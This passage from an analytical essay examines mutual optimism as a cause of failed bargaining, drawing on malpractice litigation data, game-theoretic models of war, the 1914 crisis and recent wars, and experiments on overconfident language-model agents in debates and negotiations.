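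They also found a mistake that the two sides seemed to share. Patients thought they were more likely to win if the doctor was board-certified, a mark of specialist qualification, and certified doctors were more pessimistic about their cases than other doctors. In fact, patients won less often against certified doctors, although in the 2016 slides this difference was small enough to be due to chance. A shared mistake can make a settlement too high or too low, but it doesn't make talks fail.

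### What lawyers predict and what they achieve

Researchers can ask lawyers what they expect instead of inferring it from settlements. The lawyers whom Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed overestimated their chance of reaching their minimum goals by about 7 points on average. Vasserman and Yildiz report slightly larger gaps from the same survey, 8 points for lawyers with at least ten years' experience and 10 points for the rest.

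If the lawyers on both sides of a case were each overconfident by 7 to 10 points, their estimates would be 14 to 20 points too far apart. That is well above Merlo and Tang's figure and far below Watanabe's. The comparison is rough because meeting a lawyer's minimum goal isn't the same as winning, and because the survey covered cases due for trial within a year, whereas Watanabe estimated beliefs at the start.

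The errors in individual lawyers' forecasts may matter as much as the survey's average. Lawyers' confidence ranged from about 20% to about 90%, but at most levels of confidence they succeeded around half the time, so many forecasts were much too high or much too low. Two opposing lawyers will therefore sometimes disagree widely even if the average lawyer is only slightly overconfident, and those pairs are the most likely to end up in court.

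Rejected settlement offers suggest that plaintiffs misjudge their cases more often than defendants do, about twice as often in the California personal-injury trials that Kiser and colleagues studied. The results look even worse for plaintiffs in the Florida files, where those who went to trial received an average of about $142,000, including those who lost, compared with $303,000 for those who settled after filing.

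### Why verdicts are a poor yardstick

Insurers have good reason to settle when the doctor was clearly at fault and to fight when he was not. Many of the Florida plaintiffs who went to trial may therefore have had weak cases, and their best offer may have been far below $303,000 or nothing at all, so we can't conclude that going to trial cost them $161,000 each. The California figures avoid this problem by comparing each verdict with offers in the same case.

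Tried cases are also a small minority. Holman, Vidmar and Lee (2011), in *Most Claims Settle*, found that very few Florida malpractice claims between 1990 and 2003 ended in a jury trial. In Watanabe's 2007 sample, courts decided 486 of the 5,379 claims. Judging how optimistic the parties were in the other 4,893 requires knowing how courts would have decided those claims.

The win rate used as a benchmark determines which side looks optimistic. Plaintiffs won 127 of the 486 cases, or 26%, about half the 50% that Watanabe had estimated earlier. Measured against 26%, defendants who put the plaintiff's chance at 30% were nearly right, and almost all the error was on the plaintiffs' side. If typical claims were stronger than those that reached trial, the plaintiffs' error was smaller and the defendants' was larger. The two papers use different samples, and neither rate necessarily holds for a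 typical claim.

The amounts at stake present a similar problem. In Merlo and Tang's slides, the estimates of potential compensation come from 251 court awards. But their model implies that cases with more at stake are less likely to settle, because the same difference between the two sides' estimates is then worth more money. If the awards overstate what was at stake in the settled cases, plaintiffs accepted a larger share of it than calculated and were more confident than estimated.

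### Could private information produce the same data?

*Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information* (Sieg, 2000) explains malpractice disputes by private information instead of optimism. Suppose that, as in Bebchuk's model, the defendant knows how strong the case is and the plaintiff does not. The doctors who refuse to settle are then mostly careful ones, so patients lose most trials, consistent with their 26% win rate, even though their expectations were reasonable when they made their demands.

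Private information can also explain why people bring weak claims and later drop them. Farber and White studied malpractice claims against a single hospital, using a direct measure of the quality of care. They concluded that a suit that looks baseless in hindsight may have been a sensible gamble when it was filed, because the patient did not know how good the care had been. In Watanabe's sample, plaintiffs dropped 751 claims after filing a lawsuit, on average 2.4 years into the dispute. They may have been optimists whom the evidence persuaded, or people with no strong opinion who sued to find out whether they had a case.

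Settlement dates do not clearly favor Vasserman and Yildiz's model over models with private information either. Their model implies many settlements at the very beginning, fewer in the middle and a cluster just before the trial. They cite a study of civil cases in Arizona in which 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the day itself. But they acknowledge that some models with private information imply the same U-shaped pattern.

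Attitudes to risk make beliefs even harder to infer. Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* points out that a cautious bargainer with accurate beliefs may accept the same minimum offer as a pessimist who doesn't mind risk. An injured patient who accepts $60,000 of a possible $100,000 may think her chance of winning is 75% but fear getting nothing. Merlo and Tang's method would put her estimate at 60%.

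The survey of lawyers is better evidence against private information as a complete explanation. If lawyers share a common prior, their confidence should match their success on average, even if they have different information. Lawyers whose cases are close to trial should also have accounted for what they could infer from the other side's refusal to settle. Vasserman and Yildiz therefore argue that the lawyers' overconfidence is inconsistent with a common prior. Private information could still have contributed to delay, and self-serving bias could have produced the same overconfidence without the kind of differing priors that Yildiz assumes.

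New evidence affects differing priors and self-serving bias differently. Yildiz's optimists interpret each new fact the same way, so their estimates converge. In the motorcycle experiments, plaintiffs and defendants drew different conclusions from the same file. If both sides in a malpractice suit read an expert's report as support for their own case, they may wait years to persuade each other and still disagree just as much when the trial begins.

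## War when both states expect to win

Unlike litigants, states in a dispute usually have no court to decide between them, so their fallback is to fight. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin because "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power", and end once the fighting has brought those estimates together. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, call this one of the most widely accepted explanations of war. Since 2007, however, political scientists have argued over whether it can apply to rational states.

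### When no peaceful split exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly to both and they could divide the prize beforehand. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the first state has a probability p of winning all of it, and fighting costs the two states c₁ and c₂. The first state expects p − c₁ from a war and the second expects 1 − p − c₂. Any split that gives the first state between p − c₁ and p + c₂ is therefore at least as good for both as fighting. The width of this bargaining range is the total cost of the war, c₁ + c₂.

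If the states disagree about the odds, and put their own chances of winning at p₁ and p₂, they are in the same position as the two printers, and no peaceful split exists when

p₁ + p₂ − 1 > c₁ + c₂.

Suppose two states, East and West, are disputing a province worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. West puts its chance of winning at 60%, so it wants at least 50. If East puts its own chance at 55%, it wants at least 45, and they can agree to give West anything from 50 to 55. If East puts its chance at 70%, it wants at least 60, and no split satisfies both.

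A state may also underestimate what a war will cost. This cannot rule out a deal by itself if the two states' estimated chances of winning add up to 100% and both expect some cost, but it means that less optimism is enough to do so. If East and West each expect to lose 2 instead of 10, their combined chances need to exceed 100% by only 4 points, not 20, to rule out a deal.

### Why an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence

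In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) asked how two rational states could both expect to win on the eve of a war. If their expectations conflict because each has private information, then each should learn something from the other's readiness to fight.

They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins a dollar from the other, and each pays a fee of, say, 10 cents. Alice has rolled a 4. Judging by her own die, she has three chances in six of winning and two of losing, so the game is worth about 17 cents to her before the fee. Bob would also want to play with a 4 or more. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with her 4, so she should decline, and so should Bob with a 4. Once both decline with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they decline with a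 5 as well. If both play only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays. Milgrom and Stokey's bettors decided against betting by much the same reasoning.

The theorem extends this reasoning to a broad class of crises. It assumes that the two states have a common prior, reason correctly from what they know, and both lose something by fighting. War requires both to stand firm, so either can have peace by choosing to negotiate. The negotiated terms may depend on facts that only one side knows, but not on how the states behaved during the crisis. When war is about to begin, both sides know it, and each knows that the other knows. Under these conditions, war does not occur in any equilibrium.

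To prove this, let W be the set of situations in which war breaks out. Both states know when they are in W. Whatever else a state knows, it fights only if it expects at least as much from war as from talks, so this must also be true on average across W. If r₁ is what the first state would get from talks, then

E[p₁ | W] − E[c₁ | W] ≥ E[r₁ | W],

and the same holds for the second state. Now add the two inequalities. In every situation the true chances of victory sum to 1, and so do the negotiated shares, which leaves

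1 − E[c₁ + c₂ | W] ≥ 1.

This is impossible because war is costly.

The last step assumes a common prior. If the states start from different probabilities, they average over W with different weights, and their expected chances of victory can sum to more than 1. The proof also assumes that each state considers what the enemy's decision reveals. If Alice and Bob looked only at their own dice, they would both agree to play a quarter of the time. The theorem therefore describes what rational leaders would infer from an enemy's readiness to fight, which real leaders may fail to infer.

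### Mistakes that can restore war

Fey and Ramsay show that the theorem still holds if states ignore bad news or fail to notice when expected news does not arrive, as long as their information is "nested". Information is nested if, whenever two of the sets of possibilities a state might have in mind overlap, one contains the other.

A story based on an example in their appendix shows what happens otherwise. Suppose West will win unless one of two neutral neighbours joins East. There is a 2/7 chance that the northern neighbour joins, a 2/7 chance that the southern one does, and a 3/7 chance that neither does. East does not know the neighbours' plans. West has an envoy in each capital, who writes home if that neighbour will stay out and sends nothing otherwise. When only one letter arrives, West should conclude that the other neighbour is joining the war. Instead, it rules out only the neighbour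 named in the letter and puts its chance of winning at 60%, because 3/7 is 60% of the remaining 5/7. When both letters arrive, it is certain of victory.

West therefore always puts its chance of winning at 60% or more, and East puts its own at 57%. If war costs each side 5% of the prize, no split can prevent it. On average across the three situations, West expects to win 77% of the time but wins 43%. If West also ignored the northern envoy's letter whenever it was the only one, its information would be nested. On receiving that letter, West would put its chance at 3/7, as a neutral observer with no letters would, and the theorem would apply.

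Fey and Ramsay also prove that mistakes of this kind are equivalent to non-common priors. For every game in which states with a common prior process information badly, there is another in which states reason perfectly from different priors and face the same choices with the same expected payoffs. The reverse is also true. If West believed that envoys often forget to send good news, while East thought them reliable, West would make the same decisions as if it had overlooked the missing letter. A historian could not tell from West's conduct alone which explanation was right.

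Fey and Ramsay prefer to speak of mistakes because a mistake explains the source of the disagreement, though they call the choice largely a matter of taste. Either way, the theorem does not rule out wars caused by self-serving bias. A leader with this bias gives favourable evidence too much weight, as the students in the motorcycle case did, rather than merely ignoring part of the evidence.

### Can a state always choose peace?

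Slantchev and Tarar accept the proof but reject two of its assumptions. They object most strongly to the idea that either state can stop a war by choosing to negotiate, whatever the terms.

In one of their examples, neither side is uncertain about anything. Each state has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 25. Talks would give East 80 and West 20. West expects 25 from fighting, so it prefers war. East prefers talks, and under Fey and Ramsay's rules one side's preference for talks is enough to ensure peace. Slantchev and Tarar's *Online Appendix* (2010) adds that under such rules the United States could have defeated the Iraqi insurgency simply by declining to fight it. If West can attack without East's consent and the terms of the talks cannot change, war occurs whenever either side prefers it. East can prevent war only if it is able to offer West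 at least 5 more.

The other disputed assumption is that the terms of peace do not depend on how the states behave. Suppose that East can negotiate at once and get 50. If it stands firm and West gives way, East gets 52. A weak West would give way, while a strong West would rather fight, which would leave East with 32. East gains 2 by standing firm against a weak opponent and loses 18 against a strong one, so it stands firm if it thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below 10%. In general, if ε is the gain and L the loss, East takes the risk when

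q < ε/(ε + L),

where q is the chance that West is strong. War then breaks out with probability q, although either side could have chosen peace.

Fey and Ramsay anticipated this objection. They describe a crisis in which a state that negotiates alone gets nothing, so both states stand firm and fight even though neither has private information. They excluded such cases because optimism doesn't cause those wars. But in Slantchev and Tarar's example, East would have negotiated had it known that West was strong. Its optimism therefore helped cause the war, as did the reward for standing firm.

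The two sides also disagree about how much an enemy's stance reveals. As Slantchev and Tarar point out, people bet only if they like their chances, because they gain nothing by pretending to want a bet. But a weak state in a crisis has a reason to look eager for war, since its opponent might offer better terms. East therefore cannot simply conclude from West's threats that West has good intelligence about its chances. The theorem avoids this problem by letting a bluffing state call off the war at the last moment, though it may be too late to do so once troops are moving.

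### Gambling on a weak enemy

Slantchev and Tarar argue that optimism usually causes war by making a state's offers too low. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. West knows whether it is strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. East does not know which, and can make only one offer. West accepts 65 or more if it is strong and 15 or more if it is weak.

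If East thinks there is a 30% chance that West is strong, offering 65 leaves East with 35 for certain. Offering 15 leaves East with 85 if West is weak, but leads to a war worth 15 to East if West is strong, for an average of 64. East therefore offers 15 and runs a 30% risk of war. It would offer 65 only if it thought the chance that West was strong was above 71%. Bebchuk's plaintiff, who did not know how strong her case was, took a similar gamble.

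According to Fey and Ramsay, mutual optimism does not really cause this war. Once West has refused 15, East knows that West is strong, and East would rather give up 65 than fight. With a "hot line" between the capitals, East would call with a better offer. East fights only because the rules of the game allow no second offer.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that East may still be too hopeful after a refusal. Suppose West could also be moderately strong, with an even chance of winning. East initially believes there is a 37% chance that West is weak, a 33% chance that it is moderate and a 30% chance that it is strong. East offers 15, and if West refuses, East raises its estimate that West is strong to 48%. If East could then make one more offer, it would offer 40, which a strong West would also refuse.

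They also show that if East could always prevent an attack by reopening talks over a hot line, East would never have to concede anything, because West could not carry out its threat. A real hot line would let East call but would not stop West from attacking, and it would not necessarily prevent the war. If West expected East to improve its offer after a refusal, a weak West would also refuse the first offer, so a refusal would no longer show that West was strong.

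### Is optimism necessary or sufficient for war?

Slantchev and Tarar conclude that in their basic model, war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. They call West optimistic when it is strong, and East optimistic when it thinks West is unlikely enough to be strong that East makes the low offer. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, reply that these definitions make the result true by definition. They also show that the equivalence fails if West is even slightly uncertain about East's strength.

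The earlier numbers support their complaint about the definition. Suppose East thinks there is a 70% chance that West is strong. East puts its own chance of winning at 40%, and a strong West puts its chance at 75%. These add up to 115%, less than the 120% needed to close Fearon's bargaining range. East still makes the low offer, because it yields 36 on average while the safe offer yields 35. A strong West refuses, and they fight although both would have preferred a split that gave West 67.

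Fey and Ramsay also object that war becomes less likely as East becomes more optimistic. If East's estimate of the chance that West is strong drops from 70% to 10%, East makes the same low offer, but the chance of war also falls from 70% to 10%. This is because the model assumes that East's estimate is right. If East estimates 10% when the true figure is 70%, it still makes the low offer and faces a 70% chance of war. The objection therefore does not apply to optimism that comes from bias or a mistaken prior.

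*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) models two states, either of which can start a war alone. If neither does, each keeps half of the prize. War costs each side less than a fifteenth of the prize, say 5%. In one example, a state may secretly have a new weapon, only a defence against it, or neither, each with equal probability. The table shows the chance of victory for the state named on the left and what happens in equilibrium.

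| State | Enemy has the weapon | Enemy has only the defence | Enemy has neither | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weapon | 50%, war | 30%, war | 90%, war | 57% |
| Has only the defence | 70%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace | 57% |
| Has neither | 10%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace | 37% |

States with the weapon or the defence are optimistic, because their average chance of winning is 57%, which makes war worth more than half of the prize even after its costs. Yet two states with only the defence stay at peace. Their average is high because they would beat an enemy with the weapon, but that enemy would attack whatever they decided. Their own decision matters only against enemies without the weapon, whom they would beat just half the time. War also occurs without mutual optimism, when a state with the weapon attacks one with neither.

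In another of their examples, every state would rather keep its half than fight a randomly chosen enemy, but there is an equilibrium in which eight of the nine pairings end in war. In that equilibrium, a state with no military weakness expects any other such state to attack, so its own choice matters only against a vulnerable enemy, which it would beat 65% of the time. The same game has a peaceful equilibrium, so these wars depend on each side expecting the other to attack.

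Better information can even start a war. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) shows that if both sides are optimistic and one of them then learns all the facts, war must follow. Suppose both states in the table have only the defence, West learns this about East, and East knows that West has learned it. West would no longer attack even if it had the weapon, because a state with the weapon would beat East only 30% of the time. East can therefore no longer assume that an enemy with the weapon would start the war anyway, so it bases its decision on its full 57% chance of winning and attacks.

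For states that bargain over the terms instead, Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism as an empty bargaining range, judged by each side's private information. They prove that, in a broad class of such models, mutual optimism is never both necessary and sufficient for war, though they consider only equilibria in which an unexpectedly tough demand makes its sender look strong. In an example where each state's costs are a tenth of the prize, the range is empty for only 2% of possible pairs of states, but many more pairs fight. They fight because a strong state demands more than a weak one to show its strength, and some opponents refuse.

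This shows that wars can happen without optimism on both sides, but optimism can still make war more likely. Smoking is a cause of lung cancer even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the table, war breaks out in three of the four pairings where both states are optimistic, and in two of the other five. Fey and Ramsay compare mutual optimism to two students sharing an office, where either can switch on the light. The light may be on when only one student is there, so having two in the office is not the right explanation. But a second student who might want the light on still makes it more likely to be on.

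### Priors and learning from battle

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam model states that hold different priors about how wars work, so they can know the same facts and still disagree about who would win. The states learn from each battle. A war can start because they disagree and end when the fighting has reduced the disagreement, much as Blainey thought.

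Suppose two states judge their chances by counting battles, using the same rule and starting beliefs as Yildiz's bargainers in the Florida section. Each begins 80% confident of victory, so their estimates add up to 160%, 60 points too many. If continuing the war always costs them a combined 20% of the prize, they need about 20 battles before any split can satisfy both. The side that wins more of those battles will get better terms. They may fight for longer if each hopes that more battles will persuade the other to lower its estimate.

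Fey and Ramsay (2005) object in *The Common Priors Assumption* that different priors explain too little. They say that explaining war this way is much like claiming that nations fight because they like to. If differences in education, culture and experience count as private information, it is unclear what else a different prior would represent.

They also argue that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam suppose. In one example, countries A and B consider six equally likely situations, and A would win a war in the first two. The true situation is the second, but A knows only that it is the second or sixth, and B knows only that it is the second, fifth or sixth. A therefore puts its chance of winning at 1/2, and B puts A's chance at 1/3. If both then learn that the sixth situation is false, A becomes certain that it will win, while B raises its estimate of A's chance only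 to 1/2. This widens the gap between their estimates from 17 to 50 percentage points.

This rebuts the narrow claim that states with a common prior must agree once they have seen the same event. As Fey and Ramsay acknowledge, it doesn't explain a war between states that openly disagree, because in the example B does not know what A believes. Rational states with a common prior still cannot choose a wasteful war when both openly know that someone will lose and that a better settlement is available.

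Without evidence of where priors come from, one could always invent a pair to fit a war after it had happened. This objection is weaker if the priors have a known source. In the motorcycle experiments, students randomly assigned to a role made forecasts that favoured it. If leaders are similarly biased towards their own armies, a model with different priors can represent that bias, and researchers can look for it in other evidence.

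### July 1914

The First World War is the usual example of mutual optimism. Russia's general mobilization in July 1914 was certain to bring on a European war, yet both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated when it was ordered. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) asks why Germany did not take Russia's readiness to fight as a bad sign.

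He answers that a state may attack because it has favorable intelligence about its chances or because it is highly resolved, meaning that it is willing to fight even if it will probably lose. An enemy who sees the attack cannot tell which reason explains it. Suppose Germany thinks Russia's intelligence is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. Russia mobilizes to attack if its intelligence is favorable, or if its resolve is high. If Germany believes there is only a 10% chance that Russia's resolve is high, mobilization raises its estimate of the chance that Russia has favorable intelligence from 50% to 91%. If Germany believes there is an 80% chance of high resolve, its estimate rises only to 56%, and German leaders can remain almost as confident as before.

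Fey and Ramsay's theorem allows each state to have private information about its costs of war, so high resolve does not by itself overturn the theorem, at least if resolve means caring less about those costs. But the theorem also requires that either side can stop the war, and Germany probably could not have done so just by declining to fight once Russia had decided to.

Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but still preferred war, and that French and German leaders celebrated because the enemy's decision justified their own offensive plans. If so, the celebrations are weak evidence that anyone expected to win. Public predictions of a quick victory are weak evidence too, because leaders have reason to sound confident whatever they believe, since confidence encourages the troops and seems more honourable than desperation.

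Fey and Ramsay prefer to explain the war of 1914 by a shift in power rather than by mutual optimism. They quote the German chief of staff, Moltke, who thought that Germany should fight before Russia grew stronger, while it could still come out of a war fairly well. A rising power may be unable to promise convincingly that it will not use its strength later, and its rival may then attack even if both agree about the odds. Fey and Ramsay favour this explanation because it is consistent with rational behaviour, but that is a reason only for someone who already believes that the leaders of 1914 were rational and had a common prior. The leaders' letters and war plans are better evidence of what they expected than a theorem is.

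### Evidence from many wars

The political scientist Dominic Johnson thinks leaders are systematically overconfident. In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, he argues that states exaggerate both the threats they face and their ability to deal with them. He cites Stephen Van Evera's conclusion that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740.

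Van Evera's conclusion is weaker evidence than it seems. If leaders were just as optimistic in crises that ended peacefully, optimism would not explain why the others ended in war. Losing states also tend to look overconfident in hindsight, even if their estimates were reasonable. A state that correctly puts its chance of winning at 40% still loses 60% of the time. Van Evera's claim would also hold if only one state in each war were overconfident, whereas Blainey's explanation depends on both sides' estimates.

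In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub looked for evidence in secret alliances. These treaties are a rare chance to see, long afterwards, something that one state knew and its rival did not. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects, and concluded that mutual optimism is a significant factor in conflict.

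A secret ally can create mutual optimism even if neither side is biased. Suppose East and West both think the odds are even, and then West secretly gains an ally that raises its chance of winning to 75%. East still puts its own chance at 50%, so the two estimates add up to 125%. If war costs each side 10% of the prize, there is no settlement both would accept. West could tell East about the ally, but East might suspect a bluff, and West might prefer to keep the advantage of surprise.

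This kind of evidence bears on private information, not on different priors or self-serving bias. A state that expects a war also has more reason to look for secret allies, so an association between secret alliances and conflict could partly reflect that expectation, unless the analysis fully accounts for how dangerous each dispute already was.

### Ukraine and Iran

Johnson applies his argument to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia tried to seize Kyiv at the start and failed, and he thinks it overestimated its own capabilities and underestimated both Ukraine's resolve and the support of its allies. He is interpreting how the war went, not measuring what Russian leaders believed beforehand, though the attempt on Kyiv does suggest they expected a quick victory.

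Even if Russia was badly overconfident, that does not establish mutual optimism. Suppose Russia put its chance of winning at 90% when the true figure was 50%. If Ukraine made the same estimate, then in Fearon's model both states would have preferred some settlement to war, although its terms would have heavily favoured Russia. Johnson's commentary notes that many outside observers also expected Russia to win quickly. Ukraine may have resisted because it was more hopeful than these observers, or because it found Russia's terms intolerable whatever the odds. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know what Ukrainian leaders expected in February 2022.

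The same gap exists in accounts of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In *Overconfidence is the Achilles’ heel of leaders*, written during the war, the political scientist Toft blames American overconfidence after a swift intervention in Venezuela that January. Before the fighting escalated, the US energy secretary dismissed fears about the oil market because prices had barely moved during a shorter war in 2025. Iran then used cheap drones to make the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for most tankers, which cut off a route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

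On this account, the Americans' clearest error was about the cost of the war. In Fearon's model, such an error narrows the bargaining range without closing it. Toft cites Blainey's argument about incompatible beliefs, but she does not claim that Iran's leaders expected to win. She describes a government that thinks its survival is at stake and takes risks that outsiders consider irrational. Such a government might fight even if it agreed with Washington about the likely result, because it could see the terms on offer as no better than defeat.

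## Language-model agents that each expect to prevail

Historians have to use letters and war plans to infer what leaders expected, but a researcher can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for its estimate at any point in a dispute. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already has AI agents negotiate small contracts with thousands of its suppliers. If both sides use such agents, the agents' expectations help determine whether they reach a deal. Experiments show that models can be extremely optimistic about beating each other, but they have not yet shown that this optimism makes negotiations fail.

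### Debates that both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should share one carbon market. The models, all from early 2025 or before, included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning in private. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to about 100%.

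Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four setups. In one setup, different models debated each other, and in the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and knew it.

| Opponents | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Both sides end above 50% | Both sides end above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
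| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies that see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

In 87.5% of the 240 debates, both models ended more than 50% confident that they would win. The article's text gives 61.7%, but that figure leaves out debates in which one side was between 51% and 75% confident and the other was higher. Confidence rose during the debates, even though each model had read its opponent's objections by the end.

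Private information cannot explain these averages, because with a common prior the bets would average 50% over many debates, even though each model placed its closing bet without seeing its opponent's closing speech. Different priors are also an unlikely explanation when the opponents are copies of one model. The pattern looks more like self-serving bias, since the same model favours whichever side it argues.

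The apparent optimism could also come from a habit of giving certain numbers. Prasad and Nguyen note that 73% is close to what people mean by "probably". A model that answers "about 70%" to most questions will seem optimistic about its own side even if its estimate isn't based on the debate. Asking each model for its opponent's chance of winning as well would help distinguish these explanations.

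The bets gave the models little reason to be accurate. In the rules Prasad and Nguyen gave to a model that later checked the bets, the winner collects the opponent's bet and the loser forfeits its own. A larger bet therefore increases what a model can lose without increasing what it can win, so the best bet is zero whatever the odds. The bets are better read as statements of confidence than as gambles.

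Telling the copies that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed the most extreme contradictions, but this may partly be because they repeated the number they were given. All of o3-mini's opening and closing bets in that setup were exactly 50. The article's printed prompt for the debates with visible bets also contains the sentence about a 50% chance, although the article's tables list that setup as lacking it. If the models received the printed prompt, the sentence had little effect there.

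The copies' estimates rose about as much when they could see each other's bets as when the bets were private. Seeing the bets should have moved their estimates towards a total of 100%, as in Aumann's coin example. But the experiment is not a clean test of Aumann's theorem, because a model may bluff when its opponent can see its bet. In about a fifth of the cases where a model's private reasoning contained a number, its visible bet did not match that number.

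Prompting models to consider why their opponent might win, much like listing one's own weaknesses, limited the rise in their confidence to 3 points, compared with 11 for copies without the prompt. The prompted models still ended at 70% because they started slightly higher.

The models in these debates had nothing to divide and could not settle, so the study shows mutual optimism but not impasse. If two agents bargained with the average closing beliefs of the different models, their estimated chances of winning would add up to 167%, and a deal would be possible only if a breakdown cost them more than two-thirds of the prize. The copies that had been told their chance was 50% ended at a total of 114%, which would leave room for a deal in the printers' case, where a breakdown costs 20%. But a model that states a high chance of winning may not act on it when it receives an offer.

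Some evidence suggests that models act on such numbers. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks and then to make decisions that depended on the answer. Every model was overconfident, but their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. Like an optimistic plaintiff, such an agent would turn down a fair settlement because it overestimates its chance of winning. However, the decisions did not involve an opponent, so applying the result to bargaining is an extrapolation.

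### Negotiators that know their fallback

In Liang and Xu's experiment, language models bargain as a supplier and a retailer. The supplier makes goods for 30 each, and the retailer resells them for 60. The retailer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the supplier considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by percentages that both know, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

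Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 2,160 times in total, each against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium in which both sides bargain optimally and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that end in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible profit, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
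| Share of the possible profit after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models almost always agreed, but they took more than twice as long as they should have, which lost them a third of the profit. Delay reduced the profit only because the instructions said it would. A real round between two agents takes seconds, so this loss reflects how the models bargained under those rules and doesn't estimate what a company would lose by using them.

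Both sides knew the fallback was worth nothing, so beliefs about it did not cause these losses. Excluding the cost of delay, the models lost about 4.6% of the possible profit. Nearly two-thirds of that loss came from deals with a poorly chosen quantity, about a quarter from failed talks, and the rest from deals in which one side agreed to terms that would lose it money. These loss-making deals made up 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models and none between the strongest. Most were arithmetic errors, such as a retailer paying more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

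The retailer's private information explains little of the delay, since the benchmark allows for it and still averages only 1.25 rounds. Liang and Xu attribute the rest to rules of thumb. Suppliers that moved first typically proposed about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels, instead of an offer designed to reveal which kind of retailer they faced. The agents may also have overestimated what the other side would concede later, as Yildiz's bargainers overestimate their future strength, but the experiment did not measure the agents' expectations.

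Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' strongest models with each other, and all 1,440 of those negotiations ended in a deal. So agents from separate developers can agree reliably, at least when both know that they will get nothing without a deal. The result is weaker evidence about lawsuits or wars, where each side has to estimate what its fallback is worth.

Agents can also reach high rates of agreement by accepting deals worse than their fallbacks. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several agents negotiate at once, and each has a fallback that sets the least it should accept. GPT-5.4-Mini agents that did not reason before answering agreed 99.5% of the time, but someone accepted less than that minimum in 67.8% of their deals or talks (the figure can be read either way). With reasoning, the same model agreed 95.5% of the time, and the share with a bad deal fell to 14.7%.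 Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed only 47% of the time and never accepted too little. Agents that ignore their fallback cannot fail to agree because of optimism about it, so optimism may become a larger problem as agents get better at defending their principals' interests.

### Why separate developers may build in different priors

An agent's expectations about a breakdown come largely from its training, and developers train their agents differently. One company might train its negotiator against partners that usually give way after a refusal, while another uses partners that usually retaliate. The first agent would then expect a refusal to lead to a concession, and the second would expect it to lead to retaliation. The agents' training data may also differ, with disputes ending mainly in court in one set and mainly in settlement in the other. Their rewards may differ too. Prasad and Nguyen cite research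 showing that training on human approval makes models more certain even when they are wrong, so a developer that relies heavily on such training may produce a more optimistic agent.

Liang and Xu found that developers' choices affect how models bargain. With the same instructions, the retailer's average share of the profit was 40% in talks between OpenAI's models, 50% between Google's and 70% between Alibaba's. The study could not show whether these differences in behaviour came from beliefs, ideas of a fair split or negotiating habits.

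Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, explains how such differences could cause conflict between AI systems, even if each agent does exactly what its owner wants. "Multipolar" means that several developers or governments each deploy their own powerful agents.

Part of the problem is that agents may be trained to follow different conventions. Suppose two agents repeatedly face a situation in which one has to give way. In Clifton's example, taking turns would give them average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, while giving way in a ratio of twelve to seven would give each about 0.9. One developer may train its agents to treat the first arrangement as fair and punish anyone who departs from it, while another does the same with the second. Agents from the same developer cooperate well, but when agents from different developers meet, each may punish the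 other for behaving as it was trained to. This is a fairness dispute like the one in the teachers' pay talks, and better forecasts would not resolve it.

Clifton also sees no reason to expect agents from separate developers to share a prior. Many priors may be reasonable, especially if an agent's "beliefs" are a complicated property of a neural network that nobody designed directly.

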